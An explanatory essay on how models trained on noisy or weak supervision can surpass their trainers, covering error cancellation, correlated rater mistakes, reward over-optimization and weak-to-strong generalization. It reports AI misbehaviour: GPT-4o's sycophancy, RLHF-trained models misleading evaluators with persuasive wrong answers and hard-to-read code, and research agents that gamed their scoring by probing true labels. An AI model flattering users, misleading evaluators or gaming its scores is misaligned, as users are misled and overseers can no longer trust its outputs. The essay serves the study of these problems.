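One knowledgeable person can outvote the rest of a group if the others' errors vary enough. Suppose one player in ten knows the right move and the other nine pick at random from 20 possibilities. The right move gets a probability of 14.5%, and every other move gets 4.5%. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for experts who are perfect in their own area and guess at random elsewhere. At a low enough temperature, the model beats each of these experts on any test that covers at least two areas.

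To test this in practice, they trained networks of 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks received each game as text listing the moves and the result, with no board and no statement of the rules. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

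At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give the first network's rating as about 1450. At higher temperatures, the networks lost their advantage over the players. Compared with a temperature of 1, a low temperature raised the 1000 network's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. This pattern fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

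The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its data contained too little variety. They argue that one can think of a 1000-rated player as a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player is not a 2000-rated player with random mistakes. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of the games, moves varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

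That evidence is reasonable but thin, because it comes from three datasets and mostly from openings and endgames. The more varied players were also weaker, which left more room for improvement. A small network without access to the board might also be unable to get much beyond 1500, however good its data. In a simulation with five artificial experts, the learner again beat the best of them when the experts were diverse and the temperature was low. But there too the more diverse experts were less accurate, because the researchers created diversity by adding noise to each expert's rule.

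### Three routes past the best expert

Abreu and colleagues call this cancelling of errors skill denoising and describe two other ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. The first, skill selection, relies on people writing more about subjects they know. Most published answers to legal questions, for example, come from people who know some law, whereas the proof that imitation only matches the experts' average performance assumes that each expert is equally likely to have answered any question.

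Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60%. If they wrote equally often about both fields, a model that imitated them exactly would also score 60%. If 90% of the writing on each subject came from the person who knows it, the model would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, without any change of temperature. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both of them in this way requires

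$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that an answer to that question in the training data came from expert $a$. The condition means that, on the whole, the better expert on a question must also answer it more often.

The other route, skill generalization, applies to questions that no single expert could answer. If one person knows which town a singer was born in and another knows who that town's mayor is, a model that learned from both might be able to name the mayor of the singer's birthplace.

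To test all three routes, Abreu and colleagues took the structure of a real database of facts and gave everything in it fictional names, so that no existing model could know the answers. They then created artificial experts, each with a partly wrong copy of this database. For each expert, they generated paragraphs of simple sentences about the people and places in its copy, and they trained language models on these paragraphs.

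In the denoising test, each expert had a fixed probability of being right about a given fact. When wrong, the expert gave an incorrect name of the right kind, such as one country in place of another. With 100 experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, a GPT-2 model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, which is consistent with the proof about imitation.

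To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. Experts knew 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another, yet with enough experts the model was almost always right. It did better the more closely the experts kept to what they knew. Even in the setting where they strayed most, experts wrote down only 20% of the facts that came up in areas they knew nothing about, compared with all of those in areas they had mastered.

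Generalization was much harder. The researchers trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on single facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each within a single expert's knowledge. When they asked it to combine facts known to different experts, it was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a simple shortcut based on which names often occur together. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's accuracy to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step (the town, in the example of the singer), it was right more than 60% of the time. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because each half of the answer is known to some expert.

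These artificial experts were easier to learn from than real people are. In the denoising test, each expert's errors were independent of everyone else's, as Condorcet's theorem requires, whereas real non-experts often share false beliefs. In the selection test, how much an expert wrote about an area depended directly on how much the expert knew about it. How much real people write depends on how much they think they know, what interests them, and what earns them money. In the generalization test, the experts made no false statements. The experiments therefore show that each route can work when its conditions hold, but the figure of 80% from experts who are right 20% of the time can't be used to predict what a model would gain from a hundred real people.

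## What happens when the trainers share a mistake?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that judges err independently. Take again the judges who are each right 60% of the time, and suppose that on 30% of cases they all depend on the same clue, such as a blurred patch in a photograph. On those cases they are either all right, with probability 60%, or all wrong. On the remaining 70% they err independently, as before. Each judge is still right 60% of the time. But if $M$ is the accuracy of a majority of fully independent judges, the majority is now right with probability

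$$0.7M + 0.3 \times 0.6$$

For 11 judges this gives 71% instead of 75%, and for 101 judges it gives 87% instead of 98%. As the number of judges grows without limit, $M$ approaches 1 and the total approaches 88%. Adding judges cannot help with the other 12% of cases, because every judge makes the same mistake on them.

A unanimous verdict is less trustworthy here than a divided one. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, they almost never all agree. Unanimity therefore means that they relied on the common clue, so a unanimous verdict is right only 60% of the time, compared with 98% for a divided one.

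Statisticians express this kind of dependence as an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the actual group's. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The correlation in the example is 0.3, so the effective number of judges stays below 1/0.3, or about 3.3, no matter how many are added. The formula gives the precision of an average but not the accuracy of a majority vote, which in the example is much higher than three independent judges would achieve.

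Recent measurements of shared errors come mostly from panels of language models, which some developers use as evaluators in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten was worth 3.51 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. In one of that paper's tests, the panel's 1,000 votes on 100 pairs of answers seemed to show a statistically significant preference, but not when the researchers counted each pair as one observation. Mixing model families and prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

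These figures may not hold for people, but people share mistakes too, as Wei and colleagues' image labellers did. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that working conditions may bias a whole group of evaluators in the same direction, and that the usual quality control would miss this because it looks for evaluators who disagree with the rest.

### Why comparing trainers cannot reveal it

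Three appraisers value a house at $310,000, $320,000 and $330,000. If it is worth $320,000, the first is $10,000 too low, the second is right and the third is $10,000 too high. If it is worth $280,000, they are $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 too high. The appraisals differ from each other by the same amounts in both cases, so nobody can tell by comparing them which value is the true one.

The same holds for any number of trainers. Write trainer $j$'s answer as $g_j = f + e_j$, where $f$ is the truth and $e_j$ is the error. Adding any $h$ to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves every $g_j$ unchanged. Methods like Dawid and Skene's avoid this problem only by assuming that the trainers' errors are unrelated.

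Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that the missing information can change what a developer ought to do. They construct two worlds in which the inputs, the two trainers' answers and the predictions of the system that learns from them are the same, and only the true answers differ. In one world, a system that learns from the first trainer does worse than that trainer, with an average squared error of 4.25 against 3.25. In the other it does better, with 8.25 against 11.25. The best mixture gives the first trainer a weight of 5/8 in one world and 3/8 in the other. A developer could not tell which world is real even with unlimited unlabelled data.

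The remedy for a shared mistake is a limited number of clean labels, or anchors, from a source other than the trainers, such as the house's eventual sale price. With $m$ trainers, a developer has to estimate at most $m-1$ numbers to find the best weights, however complex the learner is. The expected loss from estimating them with $n$ anchors is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$, so doubling the anchors halves this limit.

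The anchors have to cover the cases that trainers get wrong. If one photograph in 200 shows a condition that every doctor misreads, a random sample of 200 photographs with clean labels has a 37% chance of including none of them.

Li and Cai prove their results for squared error and for a linear learner that is the same for all trainers. If such a learner trains on a blend of two people's labels, its predictions are the same blend of the predictions it would have made after training on each person's labels alone. Fine-tuning a language model doesn't generally work this way, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data, so their estimates of how many anchors a developer needs may not carry over to chatbots. The argument about the appraisers doesn't depend on the type of learner.

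### Would a more capable learner copy the mistake?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a system trained on human ratings would learn the mistakes its raters share. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI that he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he describes raters' mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In cases that fool the raters, a model of human psychology would therefore predict their answers better than a model of the truth. If the system then looks for outputs with the highest predicted ratings, it will favour those that raters overrate. Yudkowsky concludes that a powerful system that perfectly learned and maximized human ratings would kill the raters.

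Critics reply that mistakes matter less as learners improve, which is clearly true of random mistakes. They also point to Rolnick and colleagues' digit experiments, in which accuracy held up even when one wrong label was especially common. Such an error has a very short description, so if capable learners copy errors of this kind, accuracy should have fallen sooner than it did.

However, the network may have learned the error without showing it. If 20% of the images of a one are labeled "seven", the network should give "seven" a probability of 20% for those images, but researchers count only its most likely answer, which is still "one". If most of the images were labeled "seven", the network would answer "seven".

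The two accounts make different predictions when the trainers' mistake follows a pattern that only a capable learner can detect. Suppose an old camera took 10% of the photographs of diseased eyes, and doctors call every one of those healthy because of its poor colour. A simple learner that cannot tell the cameras apart sees 90% of diseased eyes labelled "diseased", so it calls them all diseased and makes fewer mistakes than the doctors. A more capable learner recognises the old camera's photographs and calls those eyes healthy, as the doctors did. The critics' account predicts that mistakes decline as learners improve, while Yudkowsky's predicts that on such photographs they increase until they match the trainers' mistakes. The digit experiments don't show which is right, because the right label was still the most common one when accuracy held up.

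### What chatbot evaluators have in common

Researchers have looked for systematic mistakes in the comparisons that developers use for RLHF. The best-known candidate is a preference for agreement, which can lead to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to affirm users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of existing comparisons, which found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

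The bias seems modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human comparisons and finds that the preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. This evidence suggests that evaluators reward unwarranted agreement only on some topics and under some instructions.

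Length and confidence also sway evaluators. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose. In another study it cites, researchers trained a language model using a reward model that had learned from readers' upvotes on a question-and-answer website. The language model produced longer answers of lower quality.

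A reward model can also have biases that its evaluators lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often people and reward models prefer an answer after researchers add length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness to it. The mismatch was over 50% for jargon and vagueness but about 15% for structure. Reward models leaned towards agreeable answers about as much as people did. Some of a reward model's errors therefore come from its evaluators, while others arise because it doesn't reproduce their judgments accurately.

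### How optimization enlarges a small bias

In theory, the best solution to the last step of RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer $y$ by $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here $r(y)$ is the answer's score, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty for departing from the original model is weaker.

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and the answers are otherwise equally good. If evaluators prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score 0.5 higher. After optimization with $\beta = 1$, the model agrees with the user 62% of the time, matching the evaluators' slight preference, but this rises to 88% with $\beta = 4$ and more than 99% with $\beta = 10$.

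*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased comparisons lead to exaggerated behaviour. At first, optimization increases agreement with users if the model's original agreeing answers score higher on average than its other answers. The paper proposes a constraint that stops agreement from increasing while keeping the model as close as possible to the one training would otherwise have produced. Developers can add such a constraint only for a bias they already know about.

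Optimization can also bring out errors that are too rare to notice in the original model. A simple way to optimize is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If one answer in 1,000 contains an invented statistic, and the reward model scores such answers above all others, the highest-scoring of 10 answers will contain an invented statistic 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 answers and more than 99% with 5,000.

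Random errors in the scores do less harm than shared ones. If quality and error are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, the selected answer's quality rises on average half as fast as its score, so stricter selection wastes effort but still helps. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated on particular kinds of answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small exact model where the scores overrate two rare, poor outputs. The true reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.68 as selection becomes stricter, and then falls towards 0.10. When the scores instead overrate an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start.

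In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as reward over-optimization, in language models. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators, trained other reward models on its choices, and then optimized language models against those. The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the distance from the original model and then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

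Aouad and colleagues have now measured how far more data postpones the problem. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and they trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each prompt. In a simplified mathematical version of this set-up, they prove that the improvement $\Delta$ in true quality is limited by

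$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers, $K$ is how far optimization may move the model from the original, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, allowing more optimization no longer raises the limit, and in practice it can lower quality.

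Because of the logarithm, extra comparisons raise the limit set by the data slowly. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises it by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The best gold scores in the experiments followed the predicted curve closely, and only slightly less closely when random noise had reversed about a third of the choices. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar limit on retraining the reward model with fresh human feedback, which slows over-optimization but brings a smaller gain each round.

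In experiments of this type, the gold model is correct by definition, so the experiments measure how far a reward model departs from its evaluators. More comparisons can narrow that gap, but if the evaluators are wrong, the reward model learns their mistake more accurately.

### The overly agreeable GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

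The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also thinks the users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because it changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

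The new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests that guided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak check on this error because it relied on the same kind of people whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped train the model. If they shared a liking for agreement, both the training signal and the trial results would have favored a model that agreed with them. The expert testers judged by a different standard, which included OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave. That document discourages sycophancy, so the testers' doubts were the closest thing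 OpenAI had to clean labels.

### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

GPT-4o's users could notice that it was flattering them, and OpenAI saw the problem within days. A mistake that evaluators cannot detect would be worse, because training could then raise their approval without improving the answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF does this.

They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes with the passage and the argument to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.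 Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments on the same task, and the other from general chatbot comparisons. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows evaluators' results before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

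| Training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments on the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General chatbot comparisons | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easy program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' actual accuracy barely changed. Depending on the case, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the training, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. They did not try less hard either, since evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

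After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded truly correct outputs, accuracy improved and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

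Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that many of the results may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim, but they have not rerun the others. A reader commenting in the discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* reports that Wen defends the set-up as realistic, but disagrees.

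Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they add that this has already happened in commercial systems. They object to how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The evaluators did approve more of the wrong answers, so the study is still evidence that people with a few minutes per answer can miss errors in outputs that training has shaped to win approval. It is much weaker evidence that standard RLHF produces such outputs, and its figures should not be used to estimate how often it does.

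## Can a machine surpass its trainers in skill as well as consistency?

Goldberg's models beat the psychologists by applying the psychologists' own weights more consistently. The models could not find better weights because they learned only from the psychologists' ratings. To surpass its trainers in skill, a machine needs information that their labels do not contain. That information may come from earlier training or from the results of the machine's own attempts, such as whether it wins a game or whether its program runs.

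### Labels that point to existing knowledge

Before evaluators judge a language model's answers, developers have already trained it on more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The model has learned from that text what praise looks like. If someone wants it to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones, the labels only have to indicate which of the many distinctions it can already make is wanted, and labels with many mistakes can do that.

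Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people.

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task. Then they used it to label new examples, and it got some of them wrong.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
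3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task.

If the student scores higher than its supervisor, that is weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

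If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, so the PGR is 60%. A PGR of zero means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 100% means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a one-point change in the student's score moves the PGR by 50 points.

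The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The three kinds of task were 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics and common sense, chess puzzles with one best first move, and predicting which chatbot answers human evaluators had preferred. The last is what a reward model does in RLHF.

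| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
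| Evaluators' preferences | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Training the student further on text without labels |

With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half of the gap on the language datasets. The confidence reward adds a term to the loss that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor's labels. It helped most when the student was much larger than its supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It slightly lowered the results of smaller students.

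On chess puzzles, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Burns and colleagues got better results by using the smallest model to label examples for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled examples for the next. The same procedure brought only small improvements on the language datasets and none on evaluators' preferences.

The result for evaluators' preferences is the most relevant to chatbots, and it is the weakest. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people. The "correct" labels in this task were themselves human evaluators' recorded choices, so even a PGR of 100% would only mean that the student predicted those choices as well as if it had been trained on them directly.

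### How much of the gain comes from the supervisor?

A high PGR does not show that the supervisor's labels improved the student much. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports the student's score before and after fine-tuning. In one of its tests, a model with one billion parameters supervised a student with 13 billion on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday life.

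| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% |
| Student before fine-tuning | 73.8% |
| Student after fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels | 74.7% |
| Student after fine-tuning on correct labels | 81.2% |

The formula above gives a PGR of 31.6 / 38.1, or 83%. But the student would have had a PGR of 81% without any fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the student's starting point, and by that measure the supervisor's labels produced only 12% of the improvement that correct labels could.

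Burns and colleagues found something similar when they put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. On many tasks, the largest models did about as well this way as with fine-tuning, so the knowledge they needed was easy to elicit. In weak-to-strong generalization, the student does end up well above its supervisor, but its advantage comes mostly from pretraining, and a supervisor could not produce it in a model that lacked the knowledge.

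### The mathematics of beating a supervisor

A student fine-tuned to imitate a less skilled supervisor often stays above the supervisor's level, because it may be unable to express the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose four retina photographs have true severity scores of 10, 10, 20 and 20. Pretraining has given the student identical features for photographs 1 and 2, and identical features for photographs 3 and 4, so it must give both photographs in a pair the same score. For each pair, the score that best fits the supervisor's labels is their average.

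| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Supervisor | 13 | 9 | 22 | 16 |
| Student | 11 | 11 | 19 | 19 |

The supervisor's average squared error is 7.5 and the student's is 1. The misfit measures how far the student fails to imitate the supervisor, as the average squared difference between them. It is 6.5, which is exactly how much lower the student's error is than the supervisor's.

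Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this. If $d(a,b)$ is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

$$d(\text{supervisor}, \text{truth}) \ge d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) + d(\text{student}, \text{supervisor})$$

The proof requires three conditions. The student must be able to represent the truth exactly. Its training must find the closest fit to the supervisor among all the functions the student can represent. These functions must also form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.

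The argument is a form of Pythagoras's theorem. The supervisor is a point outside a convex region, the truth is a point inside it, and the student is the point of the region closest to the supervisor. If the angle at the student between the other two points were less than 90 degrees, moving a little way towards the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so it would not have been the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them. When the region is flat, as it is for the linear learners that Li and Cai study, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the squared distance equals that sum.

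Convexity holds when developers adjust only the last, linear layer of a network, but not in general when they adjust the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to other losses, including the logarithmic loss that developers use for classification. It also weakens the convexity condition by letting the student be a blend of several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

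Charikar and colleagues tested the theory on predicting molecules' physical properties, with a 12-layer network as the student and eight much smaller networks as its supervisors. On one dataset, the best student's error should have been at most 0.90 if the theory's conditions had held exactly, but it was 1.07. The rule still had some practical use, because the student with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit was the best of the eight, although calculating the supervisor's error requires true labels.

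Without true labels, you can't tell from the misfit which model is right. When Charikar and colleagues had the better network teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Something similar happened when they kept the larger network as the student but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250, which left the simpler network with the better features. Whether a model counts as "strong" therefore depends on what it has learned, not on its size.

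### Equally accurate supervisors, different students

How much a student can learn from a supervisor depends on whether the student can represent the supervisor's errors, rather than on how accurate the supervisor is. A student that sees only the photographs a doctor grades can easily copy the doctor's habit of grading yellow-tinted ones too severely, but it cannot copy a habit of grading too severely on gloomy afternoons.

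Li and Cai use two more invented worlds to show how much this can matter. In both, the supervisors' average squared error is 5, made up of a large part of 4 and a small part of 1. The student can represent one of these parts but not the other. It also cannot fully represent the truth, which adds 2 to its error even when the labels are correct.

In the first world, the student cannot represent the large part, so it copies only the small one. Its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the supervisors' 5. In the second world, the student can represent the large part and copies it, so its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than theirs. A developer who chose supervisors by accuracy alone would see no difference between these worlds. In a simulation with many artificial supervisors, Li and Cai found that the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70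 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when errors were structured. They leave open how large the discrepancy is in practice.

### When more teaching does harm

A large language model can represent almost any pattern of mistakes, so the limits that keep the theorem's student from learning its supervisor's mistakes may not apply to it. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited training data should imitate its supervisor perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero. In practice, the student does better than its supervisor because training ends before that point.

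They saw this happen during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training examples. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points for evaluators' preferences and 15 for the language datasets, but they found that moment by checking against correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical bounds on the student's error and recommends against excessive training. It adds that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence should match how often it is right.

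Too many labels can do the same harm as too much training. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are linear models of the same kind. Both train to completion, with nothing to stop them from fitting their data exactly. The student can still beat its supervisor, but only if the supervisor labels a number of examples within a certain range. With too few, the student learns too little of the true pattern, and with too many, it learns the supervisor's errors. When the student was larger than the supervisor, this upper limit remained under some conditions. Under others, extra labels did no harm, but the student gained only if it was large enough. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which language models also lost their advantage over their teachers as the number of teacher-labelled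 examples grew.

In the digit experiments, more labels made up for an unreliable teacher because the teacher's errors were random. A fixed model's mistakes instead follow a pattern across inputs, and more labels make that pattern easier to learn.

Burns and colleagues also have evidence on the earlier question of whether more capable learners copy their trainers' mistakes more faithfully, as Yudkowsky expects. In their experiments, larger students agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, even though all of them trained to imitate it. This supports Yudkowsky's critics, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why human supervision may turn out differently:

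- The students may have had no features suited to predicting a small model's errors. A future system may have very good features for predicting human behaviour, and so for predicting human errors. In further tests, students gained more from supervisors whose errors were hard to imitate.
- The students' pretraining text was full of people doing similar tasks well. A system that surpasses people will have no such examples of superhuman work, so its knowledge may be harder to draw out with labels.

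### AI agents search for better methods

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave the search for better training methods to AI agents. The supervisor model had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

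One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, resembles Dawid and Skene's technique for judging graders without an answer key. It treats the student's opinion before fine-tuning as a first estimate, estimates how often the supervisor errs on examples of each kind, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. For example, say the student gives answer A a probability of 80%, while the supervisor picks B and is right 70% of the time on such examples. The probability of A is then

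$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

The method therefore trains the student towards A, against the supervisor's label. It then repeats the estimates with the newly trained student.

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, changing only the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking programs. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programs. Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and gained half a point, which is within random variation. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account identifies it as the Bayesian one, with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method's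 value for a production model is still unknown.

The agents also had help that a person overseeing a superior system would lack. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from the true labels, so they could keep whatever happened to score well. Some agents worked out the true label of a test question by changing their answer to it and watching whether the score rose. On the mathematics task, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem. On the programming task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

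The score of 0.97 is evidence that much better methods exist for this pair of models, and that agents can find them when someone already has the answers. A method found on checkable tasks is useful on uncheckable ones only if it transfers to them. The transfer to mathematics is encouraging, but the results on programs and on Claude Sonnet 4 show that developers can't assume a method will transfer.

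Uzunoğlu and colleagues also need true labels, but they take them from a different test. They use these to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its answer is correct. They then apply the network to other tests, keep only the supervisor's labels that it rates most likely to be correct, and train the student on those. In the example with the 13-billion-parameter student, this raised the score to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% reached with correct labels. Across eight pairs of models, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two. The network became unreliable when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess, so the method reduces the need for trusted labels on a new task but still requires them on a similar one.

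### Learning from results instead of labels

In all of these experiments, someone or something still told the student which answers were right. In a game, the rules determine who wins, so a program can learn from the results of its own play. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. Charikar and colleagues cite its 37th move in one of their games as an example of play that seemed beyond human imagination.

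AlphaGo began by imitating human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), used none. It learned by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search looked ahead from these suggestions to find better moves. Training adjusted the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search stronger.

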